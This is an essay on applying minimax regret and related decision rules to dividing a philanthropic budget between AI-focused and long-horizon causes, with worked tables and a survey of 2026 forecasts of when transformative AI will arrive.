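*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) uses an imaginary disease called x-pox to show why a planner might divide patients between treatments. Everyone in a community catches it, and everyone who goes untreated dies. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which one. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everybody or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the community, exactly half will survive. The two possible mistakes are equally large, so the formula gives an even split. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

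The 2005 paper adds probabilities to the example. Treatment B works with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.3. An agency that maximises the expected number of survivors gives everyone B and accepts a 30 per cent chance that humanity dies out. An agency that values survival on a logarithmic scale, on which each death matters more when fewer people remain, gives B to 70 per cent. If patients chose for themselves, they would all choose B. Donors acting separately on the same forecasts could likewise all fund the same cause, so a split is easier for a single large funder or a coordinated group.

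Manski has found that people object to dividing patients between treatments because it treats identical people differently. This objection applies much less to a foundation that funds two causes. A more relevant limit is that the parts of a split may affect each other. In Manski's example of carbon policy, a government can set different rules for different households, but all their emissions change the same climate. A funder has a milder version of this problem if success in AI-focused work determines whether long-horizon reforms survive the arrival of transformative AI in 2030. The total good done is then no longer the sum of what each part would do alone, so the 64 per cent is only approximate.

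### How the split responds to new estimates

If the whole budget must go to one option, the choice switches from AI work to long-horizon causes when the 2030 payoff of AI work drops below 80 units. The AI share of a split budget changes much less around that point, falling from 50.5 per cent at 81 units to 49.5 per cent at 79. The table below varies each of the four payoffs in turn across its illustrative range.

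| Payoff that changes | Range | Share to AI-focused work |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused work, 2030 | 60 to 200 | 38% to 77% |
| AI-focused work, 2070 | 5 to 40 | 62% to 82% |
| Long-horizon work, 2030 | 6 to 45 | 70% to 60% |
| Long-horizon work, 2070 | 35 to 85 | 78% to 55% |

This steadiness is a practical reason to prefer a split when the inputs are guesses. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) makes a similar case for medical trials. In its example, a trial has 100 successes and 99 failures, and the alternative to treatment is worth zero. A planner who follows the average result treats everyone, but would treat no one if a single success had been a failure. The paper's rule instead uses the average of squared regret, which penalises large regrets more heavily. It treats 54 per cent of people, and 46 per cent after the one result changes. The rule guards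 against chance errors in a sample, and the funder has no sample, but in both cases a small change in the evidence should not shift the whole allocation.

### When extra money does less good

Doubling the money given to a cause rarely doubles the good it does, because the first grants usually go to the strongest applicants and later ones go to weaker projects. A simple model of this makes the good each cause does proportional to the square root of the money it receives. Giving a cause half the budget then does about 71 per cent as much good as giving it the whole budget.

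The payoff of a split is now 120√f + 30√(1 − f) if AI arrives in 2030 and 10√f + 60√(1 − f) if it arrives in 2070. Even a funder who knew the date would divide the money a little, because the first dollars in the weaker cause do more than the last dollars in the stronger one. The best share for AI-focused work is 94 per cent if arrival is in 2030, with a payoff of 123.7, and 3 per cent if arrival is in 2070, with a payoff of 60.8. Regret has to be measured from these new maximums:

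Regret if AI arrives in 2030: 123.7 − 120√f − 30√(1 − f)

Regret if AI arrives in 2070: 60.8 − 10√f − 60√(1 − f)

The two regrets are equal when f is about 56 per cent, which makes the largest regret about 13.7 units. This is less than half of the 32 units under proportional returns, because each cause keeps its most productive grants. This split achieves 89 per cent of the best possible payoff if AI arrives early and 77 per cent if it arrives late.

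The AI share depends on which cause runs short of good projects. It falls to 47 per cent if only AI-focused work has square-root returns, perhaps because there are few people to hire before 2030, and rises to 71 per cent if only long-horizon work does. These calculations hold the payoff of the full $100 million fixed, so the cause with diminishing returns achieves more with a small budget than it would under proportional returns. It therefore loses less of its payoff when some of the money goes to the other cause.

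Manski also considers another kind of diminishing returns, in which the planner values each extra unit of good less. If the planner values good on a logarithmic scale, equal percentage losses count equally. With the original payoffs, Manski's formula for this case gives 47 per cent of the budget to AI-focused work. The funder then achieves about 61 per cent of the best possible payoff, whether transformative AI arrives around 2030 or 2070. A funder should estimate how quickly good grants run out separately from deciding how much an extra unit of good matters, because only the second is a value judgement.

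### Minimum project sizes and fixed costs

Many projects achieve nothing below a certain size. A new research institute, for instance, needs staff and premises before it can produce any research. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, Manski (2008) therefore limits the claim that minimax regret always recommends a division. The claim covers only cases without large fixed costs or ethical objections to dividing.

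If the smallest useful long-horizon programme costs $50 million, the funder can no longer give it $36 million. The best remaining split is half and half, with a largest regret of 45 units, compared with 50 units for giving everything to AI-focused work. If the smallest programme costs $60 million, the best split has a largest regret of 54 units, so the funder does better to put everything into AI-focused work. The two options have the same largest regret when the smallest programme costs about $56 million.

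A minimum size for AI-focused work alone doesn't rule out a split in this table. Even if that work needed at least $80 million, an 80–20 split would have a largest regret of 40 units. But if the two programmes' minimum sizes add up to more than $100 million, the funder cannot run both unless other donors share the cost.

Running two programmes may also cost more than running one, because the funder needs experts in both fields and each team must find and check its own grants. In *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), lecture slides from the economics research centre CeMMAP, Manski subtracts a fixed amount from the payoff of every divided allocation to represent a moral concern about treating people unequally. The same subtraction can represent overheads. The split has about 18 fewer units of regret than the best undivided choice, so it is worth making only if the second programme's overheads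 reduce the good done by less than 18 units. A foundation with $100 million could probably meet that condition easily, but a donor with $10,000 might not, because the time needed to study a second cause could be worth more than the protection from regret.

### Revising the split as evidence arrives

Manski's *adaptive* version of the rule recalculates the split in each period, using whatever the planner has learned by then. The 2009 paper illustrates it with a school district that is considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Under the existing curriculum, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in the four years after middle school. The average under the new programme is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 4. The formula assigns (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5 per cent, of pupils to the new programme.

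A year later, 90 per cent of the first group in the programme have completed a grade. Their eventual average must then be between 0.9 and 3.9, so the share for the next group becomes (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9), or 40 per cent. The district repeats the calculation as each year's results come in.

| Years of results | Possible average under the programme | Share of pupils assigned to it | Average grades completed by that year's pupils |
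|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% | 3.10 |

The district never has to put a whole year's pupils through an untested programme, and it learns from those who take part how well the programme works. X-pox is a starker example if people fall ill in two waves. An agency that splits the first wave equally between the treatments loses half of those patients but learns which treatment works, so it can save everyone in the second wave.

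Only part of this second benefit carries over to the funder. A grant to AI-focused work can show what share of the money recipients are able to use well before 2030, but not when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose the funder pays out the budget over several years and the first grants show that the figure is 30 per cent, not the 60 per cent assumed so far. The 2030 payoff then falls to 60 units, and the recommended AI share falls to 38 per cent. If recipients can use 80 per cent, the payoff rises to 160 units and the recommended AI share rises to 72 per cent.

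Evidence about the arrival date changes the split only if it changes a payoff or rules out a date. The formula contains no probabilities, so raising the chance of 2030 from one in five to four in five leaves the share at 64 per cent. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, the 2030 column disappears and the rule moves all the remaining money to long-horizon work at once. In the school example, the range narrows a little each year, so the share changes gradually. With only two columns, the share could stay the same for years and then change completely, which is a serious weakness in a planning tool.

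The adaptive rule also treats each period as a separate problem. Manski considers this an advantage, because the planner never has to accept worse results for today's pupils to benefit later ones. But doing as well as possible in each period, given what the planner knows, doesn't necessarily minimise the largest regret over all periods combined. In particular, a funder can't use the rule to decide how much of a fixed budget to hold back.

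### Holding part of the budget in reserve

Suppose the funder puts a share r of the $100 million in reserve and spends the rest on AI-focused work now. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, it comes too suddenly for the funder to use the reserve, so the reserve is worthless. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, the reserve goes to long-horizon work and does as much good as it would have at the start. The calculation leaves out investment growth because a patient fund, which invests money now and grants it decades later, would need its own row in the table.

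The payoff is 120(1 − r) if AI arrives in 2030 and 10(1 − r) + 60r if it arrives in 2070. The regrets are:

Regret if AI arrives in 2030: 120r

Regret if AI arrives in 2070: 50(1 − r)

The two regrets are equal when r is 50/170, or about 29 per cent. The largest regret is then about 35 units, slightly worse than the 32 units from dividing all the money now. Money in reserve and money in long-horizon work both achieve 60 units per $100 million if AI arrives in 2070, but if it arrives in 2030, long-horizon work still achieves 30 while the reserve achieves nothing. On these assumptions, a funder who can choose among all three uses should therefore hold no reserve.

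The case for a reserve depends on getting some warning. Suppose the funder could see an early arrival coming and move the reserve into AI-focused work in time. The reserve then beats long-horizon work if $100 million spent at the last minute would do more than 30 units of good, a quarter of what it does when spent today. If it would do 60 units, the best reserve is about 45 per cent of the budget, and the largest regret falls to about 27. A funder who wants to keep money back should find out what AI safety groups could do with a sudden grant a year before transformative AI arrives. If they could only raise salaries, the funder would do better to spend the money now.

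Other models of when to spend use probabilities for the arrival date. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool for funders who want to improve the outcome of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 per cent. Ignoring investment returns, funders would still have 77 per cent of their money after five years of spending 5 per cent a year, and 12 per cent after five years of spending 35 per cent.

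The result of such a model also depends on what leftover money is worth. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors choose a spending rate once a decade, and the value of any capital left after AGI arrives grows with the logarithm of the amount. This assumption favours saving more than assuming that the reserve becomes worthless does. Because the model resets spending only once a decade, it offers little guidance to someone deciding what to do before 2030.

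### Why a funder may abandon the plan

A funder who spends in stages and chooses a plan by minimax regret can end up abandoning it halfway when they apply the same rule again, even if they have learned nothing new. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, explain this with a student who has an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be easy or hard. The payoffs below are illustrative numbers that satisfy the paper's conditions.

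| Plan | Payoff, easy exam | Payoff, hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 7 | 2 | 8 |

The student picks the middle plan and plays on the first day. On the second day, she can no longer study for two days. If she compares only the options she still has, the best available payoff is 7 for an easy exam and 4 for a hard one. Her largest possible regret is 3 if she studies now and 2 if she plays, so she plays again. She ends up with the plan that had the largest regret of the three at the start. Her choice changed even though she learned nothing new about the exam, because losing the option to study on both days reduced the regret from playing if the exam is hard.

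The funder can make the same mistake. Suppose the $100 million comes in two instalments of $50 million, and the funder plans to give 64 per cent of the total to AI-focused work. Because AI work seems more urgent, the funder spends the whole first instalment on it. Under the plan, that leaves about $14 million of the second instalment for AI-focused work and $36 million for long-horizon work. But if the funder draws up a new table for the remaining $50 million, they get the 64 per cent share again and give another $32 million to AI-focused work. AI-focused work then receives 82 per cent of the total, and the largest regret, measured against the original options, is 41 units instead of 32.

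Halpern and Leung's simplest remedy is to keep every option from the start in the comparison, including those no longer available. On the second day, studying then has a regret of 6 and playing a regret of 8, so the student studies. They prove that this prevents such reversals as long as the decision-maker learns nothing new. Some philosophers and economists object that it is irrational to let lost opportunities influence a choice, since nobody can act on them. The objection has less force for a funder with a fixed budget, because the early grants still count towards what the $100 million achieves, and the table is meant to limit how far that total falls short of the best possible.

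The objection is stronger when new money arrives each year. In Manski's school example, each year's pupils are a new group, and the district can do its best for them without considering how it treated the previous group. A foundation with new income each year is in a similar position if it judges each year's grants separately, but a foundation spending down a fixed endowment is closer to the student.

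New information makes the problem harder. Halpern and Leung describe a version in which the exam may also be long or short, and the student learns after the first day whether it will be hard or easy. At the start she prefers to play and then study. After the first day she prefers to play again, whichever she learns, even with the original options still in the comparison. To prevent this, her beliefs must also meet a technical condition, which is roughly that she can calculate a plan's regret at the start by combining the regrets it would have after each possible piece of news. Few funders could check whether their beliefs about AI meet that condition.

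Another remedy, which Halpern and Leung call *sophistication*, is to predict one's later choices and rule out any plan one would not carry through. A student who knows she won't study on the second day removes the middle plan from her list. The remaining plans have regrets of 7 for studying on both days and 8 for playing on both, so she starts studying today. A funder who expects to draw up a new table for the second instalment can likewise predict that giving the whole first instalment to AI-focused work will lead to a total share of 82 per cent. With proportional returns, the funder can avoid this by dividing each instalment 64 to 36, because a new table for the second instalment then gives the same division as the original plan.

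## How the list of options changes the recommendation

The funder could also put the $100 million into a patient fund and grant it decades from now. Suppose, for illustration, that the fund yields 20 units of good if transformative AI arrives in 2030 and 110 if it arrives in 2070. The 20 units assume that some of the fund's later grants would still help after an early arrival, whereas the reserve in the earlier calculation was worthless in that case. At 3 per cent a year above inflation, $100 million grows to about $326 million in forty years, so each $100 million granted then would have to do only about 34 units of good to reach the 110 units.

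| Option | Payoff, 2030 | Payoff, 2070 | Regret, 2030 | Regret, 2070 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused work | 120 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Long-horizon work | 30 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Patient fund | 20 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Adding the fund to the list of options changes the minimax regret recommendation from AI-focused work to long-horizon work, even though the payoffs for both causes stay the same and the funder doesn't choose the fund.

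The recommendation changes because the best payoff in the 2070 column rises from 60 to 110, which adds 50 to the regret of both original options in that column. AI-focused work already had its largest regret there, and that figure rises from 50 to 100. Long-horizon work's regret there rises from 0 to 50, but its largest regret is still the 90 in the 2030 column.

The result looks stranger when the options are compared two at a time. AI-focused work beats long-horizon work, with a largest regret of 50 against 90. The patient fund also beats long-horizon work, with a largest regret of 10 against 50, because it gives up 10 units if AI arrives early and gains 50 if AI arrives late. AI-focused work and the fund tie at 100 each. Long-horizon work therefore loses to each rival separately but wins when all three are on the list. Adding the fund, which is a better way to help in the 2070 scenario,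 leads the funder to move the money from AI-focused work to long-horizon work, which does little more than half as much good as the fund in that scenario.

The recommendation also depends on the patient fund's 2070 payoff. It remains AI-focused work if the payoff is below 100 units, becomes long-horizon work between 100 and 160, and becomes the fund itself only above 160. A funder who can't tell whether the fund would yield 95 or 105 units is therefore unsure which of the other two causes to support.

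### What happens when the funder can split the money

Long-horizon work wins because it is a compromise between the dates, but the funder can make a better compromise by dividing the money. Assuming again that returns are proportional to spending, an equal split between AI-focused work and the patient fund yields 70 units if AI arrives in 2030 and 60 if it arrives in 2070, compared with 30 and 60 for long-horizon work. The split is better at the early date and equally good at the late one, so the funder has no reason to give long-horizon work anything.

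Minimax regret gives the same recommendation once the list includes splits. AI-focused work and the fund each have a maximum regret of 100 units, so the earlier formula gives them equal shares. The largest regret from an equal split is 50 units.

Before the fund appeared, the best split gave 64 per cent to AI-focused work and had a largest regret of 32. The funder now has more choices but a larger regret, because the standard for 2070 has risen by 50 units. Measured against the new standard, the old split has a largest regret of 82. A funder therefore can't use the size of the largest regret to judge which of two lists is better, since a low figure may only reflect a short list.

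Long-horizon work drops out of the recommendation abruptly once the fund's 2070 payoff passes about 66 units, because above that level some mixture of AI-focused work and the fund does better at both dates. This result assumes that returns are proportional to spending. Under the earlier square-root model, AI-focused work and the fund get about 40 per cent each, and long-horizon work keeps the remaining fifth. The zero allocation is therefore weak guidance for a funder who thinks the first few grants in each field are much better than the later ones.

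Even when the money can be split, an option that receives none of it can change the result. Suppose the patient fund were much worse, yielding nothing if AI arrives in 2030 and 70 units if it arrives in 2070. The best split would give it no money, but including it as an option would cut the share for AI-focused work from 64 per cent to 57 per cent. This is a much smaller change than moving $100 million from one cause to another.

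### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Minimax regret lacks a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding an option, or changing its payoffs, should not alter the choice among the others unless the funder might actually choose the new or changed option. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on this ground in 1954. Maximin has the property because each option's worst payoff is the same whatever else is on the list. In the worked table, it picks long-horizon work with or without the fund.

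Without independence, a person who minimises regret has no single ranking of the options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player, Ida, regards three of her four actions as equally good. When one of the three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. No single ranking can describe both choices, so the theory has to specify what she would choose from each possible list.

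Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can be made the minimax regret choice by adding one more option with suitable payoffs. The new option has to be far better than the option it is meant to favour in the scenario where that option was already the best, and very bad in every other scenario. The remaining options then have even more regret in the first scenario than the favoured option does, and the new option's regret in the other scenarios rules it out.

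The worked table leaves plenty of room for this. An advocate of AI-focused work could propose an emergency programme that yields 140 units if AI arrives in 2030 and nothing if it arrives in 2070. An advocate of the patient fund could propose a locked endowment that cannot pay out for decades, so it yields nothing if AI arrives in 2030 and 170 units if it arrives in 2070.

| Options on the list | AI-focused work | Long-horizon work | Patient fund | Extra option | Choice |
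|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two original causes | 50 | 90 | – | – | AI-focused work |
| The same, plus the patient fund | 100 | 90 | 100 | – | Long-horizon work |
| All three, plus the emergency programme | 100 | 110 | 120 | 110 | AI-focused work |
| All three, plus the locked endowment | 160 | 110 | 100 | 120 | Patient fund |

The figures are largest regrets. In every row below the first, the newly added option loses, but adding it helps a different option. Anderson and Zachary worry that when public planners choose among projects from competing firms, a firm could submit a proposal it never expects to win in order to help another of its bids. A foundation's staff could be tempted to do the same. They could also change the recommendation without lying, because an enthusiast for long-horizon work can sincerely believe a hopeful estimate for a patient fund.

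Another of their results covers rules that combine the regrets differently, for instance by adding their squares. Suppose there are at least three options and the rule minimises a continuous function of the regrets that never falls when a regret rises. If the rule also satisfies independence, it must make the same choices as minimising expected cost for some assignment of probabilities to the scenarios.

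For example, adding the patient fund raises the 2070 regret of both original options by 50 units. Independence requires that this not change how the two compare, and the same holds for any amount added to both options in any column. Ranking the options by total regret meets this requirement. The totals for AI-focused work and long-horizon work are 50 and 90 before the fund is added and 100 and 140 afterwards, a difference of 40 both times. Fixed but unequal column weights would also meet it, because both options would still gain the same amount. Ranking by largest regret fails because the extra 50 raises the largest regret of only one option. Fixed column weights function as probabilities, so a funder who insists on independence has to accept what is in effect a probability for 2030.

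### Choices that run in a circle

A board with many options might compare them in pairs, keeping the winner each time. Under minimax regret this can go badly wrong because, as Anderson and Zachary show, pairwise choices can form a circle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A circle can occur with three arrival dates but not with two, because with two dates each pairwise choice goes to the option with the higher total payoff, and totals can always be ranked. The payoffs below are illustrative.

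| Payoff | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2045 | Arrival in 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Grant B | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Grant C | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Grant A is 10 units better than B at two of the dates but 20 units worse in 2070. In a table of just these two, A's largest regret is 20 and B's is 10, so the rule ranks B above A. By the same reasoning, it ranks C above B and A above C. A board that compares the grants two at a time, keeping the winner, will therefore fund whichever one it considers last. If it puts all three in one table, each has a largest regret of 20 and they tie, which is a much fairer description of these numbers.

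### Grants judged one at a time

Boards often vote on each grant separately, and this too can change the outcome. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, a planner considers two identical projects that don't affect each other. Approving either one leads to a regret of 3 units in scenario A and none in scenario B. Rejecting it leads to no regret in A and 4 units in B. If the planner judges each project separately, both should go ahead, because the largest possible regret is 3 for approving a project and 4 for rejecting it. If the planner considers them together, the largest possible regret is 6 for approving both, 8 for rejecting both and 4 for approving just one, so the planner should approve one and reject the other.

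The funder can have this problem even with the original two causes. Suppose the $100 million comes as two grants of $50 million, each of which must go entirely to one cause. If the funder considers each grant separately, its largest regret is 25 for AI-focused work and 45 for long-horizon work, so both grants go to AI-focused work and the total regret could reach 50. If the funder considers the grants together, giving one to each cause limits the largest regret to 45. A funder who cares about what the whole budget achieves should decide jointly, because one grant can then offset the risk of the other. Maximin has the same problem.

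Regret adds a further difficulty when the set of candidates changes. Anderson and Zachary give another example with three projects whose benefits add up. The table restates the example's costs as payoffs.

| Payoff of each project | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

With all three projects available, minimax regret recommends funding only Y, with a largest regret of 2. If Z withdraws, it recommends funding X and Y together, with a largest regret of 1. Project X therefore gets money only if Z isn't a candidate, even though Z wouldn't be funded anyway. This happens because of scenario C, where X and Y together yield 1 unit. That is 3 units short of the best result when Z is available, since Y and Z together would yield 4, but only 1 unit short when Z isn't.

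The example matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to choose which network reinforcements to start each year. In the 2023 published version of their paper, Anderson and Zachary report that such drawbacks persist even when the problem is restricted further.

### Why the list might be allowed to matter

Some decision theorists accept all these results and still defend regret rules. One defence is to list conditions that reasonable choices should meet, called *axioms*, and prove that only a regret rule meets them all. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) brought several such systems into one framework. Anderson and Zachary count eight axioms that together single out minimax regret.

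Most of the axioms sound harmless. Monotonicity requires that if the chosen option is no better than another at any date, the other is acceptable too. Ambiguity aversion requires that a mixture of two acceptable options also be acceptable. Another axiom, named independence, applies when some of the money is already committed. If half the $100 million has to go to the same project whatever the funder decides, that commitment halves every regret in the table, so the funder should choose for the other half as they would have for the whole. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, point out that maximin violates this axiom. They also explain a symmetry axiom, under which no scenario counts as more or less likely than another. A funder with a firm opinion about arrival dates would reject it.

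The axiom of *independence of never strictly optimal alternatives* replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) includes it in a restatement of Stoye's system. Under this axiom, an added option may change the choice among the existing ones only if it is strictly better than all of them in some scenario. The patient fund qualifies because it does best in the 2070 scenario. A fund yielding 20 and 55 units would not qualify, and adding it would leave every existing regret unchanged.

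Adding an option that is worse than another in every scenario can change what people choose. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 106 people could have either $6 or a nice pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When another 115 people were also offered an uglier pen, 2 per cent took it, but the share taking the nice pen rose to 46 per cent. A decoy like this can't change what minimax regret recommends, because regret is measured against the best option in each scenario, and the decoy is never the best.

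It is less clear how far the axioms justify the rule. Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) notes that a similar set of axioms leads to expected utility if they must hold whatever options are on the list. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the list should matter, which is the question the axioms were supposed to help answer. Gulko and Leung also show that replacing one axiom produces a mirror-image rule, which keeps as far as possible from the worst option in each scenario instead of as close as possible to the best. Adding a decoy can change what that rule recommends. Gulko and Leung think the choice between the two rules depends on the person and the problem. For a funder, distance from the best option seems more relevant, because it measures the good left undone, whereas doing better than a bad alternative does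 not in itself help anyone.

Stoye treats the dependence on the list as a sign of what the chooser doesn't know. Someone with definite probabilities for the dates could weigh the columns and ignore options they won't choose, but someone without them will behave differently when the list changes. Stoye uses this behaviour to identify uncertainty without probabilities. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives axioms for a person who anticipates regret but may still judge some states more likely than others. Savage's rule, extended to allow for a range of probabilities, is a special case.

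Another, simpler argument is that missed opportunities are real losses. If a funder spends the whole budget on AI-focused work and AI arrives in 2070, they miss the chance to do 50 more units of good, or 100 more if a patient fund was also available. Adding the fund therefore gives the funder good reason to find that choice less attractive. The argument is a much weaker reason to prefer long-horizon work, which also looks worse compared with the fund.

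Manski argues that people need to choose reasonably from the options they actually face, and that their choice need not be consistent with what they would have chosen from a different list. On this view, a rule is rational if it never picks an option when another is at least as good in every scenario and better in some. This standard is lenient, but a funder who gives everything to long-horizon work fails it, because splitting the money equally between AI-focused work and a patient fund is better in one scenario and no worse in the other. The funder can actually choose that split, since money is divisible. Manski's defence therefore covers the regret rule only when the list includes every available option.

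### Drawing up the list

A funder who uses minimax regret should decide which options qualify before anyone estimates payoffs, because once the estimates exist, everyone can see which additions would help their favourite. A workable rule might admit any use of the $100 million that the board could approve this year and that a named organisation is ready to carry out. The funder should apply the rule even to options nobody on the board likes.

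Each option on the list must be one the funder could carry out. A foundation that has to spend its money within ten years can't run a patient fund, so the fund shouldn't raise the standard for 2070, and AI-focused work remains the better undivided choice. If the board could set up a fund but future trustees would probably raid it, the funder should lower the fund's payoff to reflect that risk. If the payoff falls below 100 units, the fund no longer changes the undivided choice.

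Only an option with the highest value at some date can change the other options' regrets, so the funder can focus on checking those values. In the worked list, they are the 120 units for AI-focused work in 2030 and the 110 for the patient fund in 2070. Overestimating either one raises the regret of every other option in its column.

A board can keep regrets from changing as candidates are added or withdrawn by fixing the standard separately from the list of candidates. This extends Halpern and Leung's remedy of keeping lost options in the comparison. For example, a foundation could set its comparison list at the start of a grant round, giving a standard of 120 units for 2030 and 110 for 2070, and keep it until the round ends. If an applicant then withdrew, every other applicant's regret would stay the same. The board would still have to defend its standard, but only once and openly.

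*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) studies a person who must pay to learn what each option is worth and wants to minimise regret. With more options, this person often becomes more likely to investigate none and take the fallback, for fear of searching the wrong ones. Recommendations about where to look first can reduce the problem. For a funder, this favours a short list with a clear order of research over an open call for every conceivable use of the money.

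Splits belong on the list from the start, unless minimum project sizes or overheads rule them out. The funder should then leave out each option in turn and repeat the calculation. The worked table gives these results:

| Options on the list | Best undivided choice | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Long-horizon work | 50% AI-focused work, 50% patient fund |
| Without AI-focused work | Patient fund | 83% patient fund, 17% long-horizon work |
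| Without long-horizon work | Tie between the other two | 50% AI-focused work, 50% patient fund |
| Without the patient fund | AI-focused work | 64% AI-focused work, 36% long-horizon work |

The recommended option for a board that puts all its money in one place changes whenever the list does, but the recommended splits vary less. Whenever AI-focused work is on the list, it receives between 50 and 64 per cent of the money. A board could therefore commit half its money to AI-focused work without settling anything else. Where the other half goes depends on whether the patient fund is feasible, so the board should look into its legal power to hold money for decades before it refines any other estimate.

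Anderson and Zachary suggest a further check, *median regret*, which compares each option with the median payoff in its column instead of the best payoff. With the two original causes, the medians are 75 units for 2030 and 35 for 2070. AI-focused work wins because it falls at most 25 units short, against 45 for long-horizon work. Adding the patient fund changes the medians to 30 and 60. These equal the payoffs of long-horizon work, so it has no shortfall at either date and wins. In this table, adding the fund therefore reverses the choice under median regret, as it does under ordinary regret.

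Exaggeration has less effect on median regret. An advocate who raises the fund's 2070 payoff from 110 to 1,000 leaves the median at 60, and the general method for making any chosen option win no longer works. But the median responds to options that ordinary regret ignores. For example, a weak programme that yields nothing in 2030 and 20 units in 2070 is worse than long-horizon work at both dates. Adding it to the two original causes changes the medians to 30 and 20, and the choice switches from AI-focused work to long-horizon work. Listing the patient fund twice under different names also changes the result, from long-horizon work to the fund. A funder who tries median regret should first remove duplicates and any option that another one beats at every date.

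## How the choice of arrival dates changes the recommendation

The worked table allows transformative AI to arrive only in 2030 or 2070. Forecasters in 2026 think both years are possible, but they also take seriously an arrival in 2027, in 2045 or not at all this century. They are often predicting different events, so a funder who uses one of their dates needs to check which event it refers to.

### Where 2030 and 2070 fall among current forecasts

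*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

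The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the expert figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, and a 20 per cent chance of no AGI by 2100. On these numbers, 2030 is very early and 2070 is fairly late, but neither is absurd.

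The panel also forecast how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave level 9 or 10 an average probability of 35 per cent. Those levels are arguably closer to "as large as the industrial revolution" than the definition of AGI is, and the forecast makes an early arrival look more likely.

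Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years (2029 to about 2126). The year 2030 is near the start of that interval, and 2070 is well inside it. Ord gave the same median in a July interview with Rob Wiblin.

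Ord argues that everyone's forecast should span a wide range of arrival dates, because well-informed people disagree and many of them are very unsure. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is known for early forecasts. Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80 per cent interval ended after 2050.

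Several forecasts from November 2026 put a lot of weight on transformative AI arriving in the next few years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, believes there is a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

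Others expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

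There is some evidence that the spring panel underestimated the speed of AI progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The evaluator METR had already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. But one result on software tasks is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the panel defined AGI as outperforming professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

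The year 2070 comes from an older debate. Ord notes that the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five within five years. Fifty years from 2020 is 2070. In the early 2020s, forecasters also estimated the risk of an AI takeover by 2070. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 43 superforecasters once gave AGI a 12 per cent chance by 2043 and 40 per cent by 2070. An arrival in 2070 was therefore somewhat earlier than the middle of that panel's range, but it is in the later part of the range for most current forecasters.

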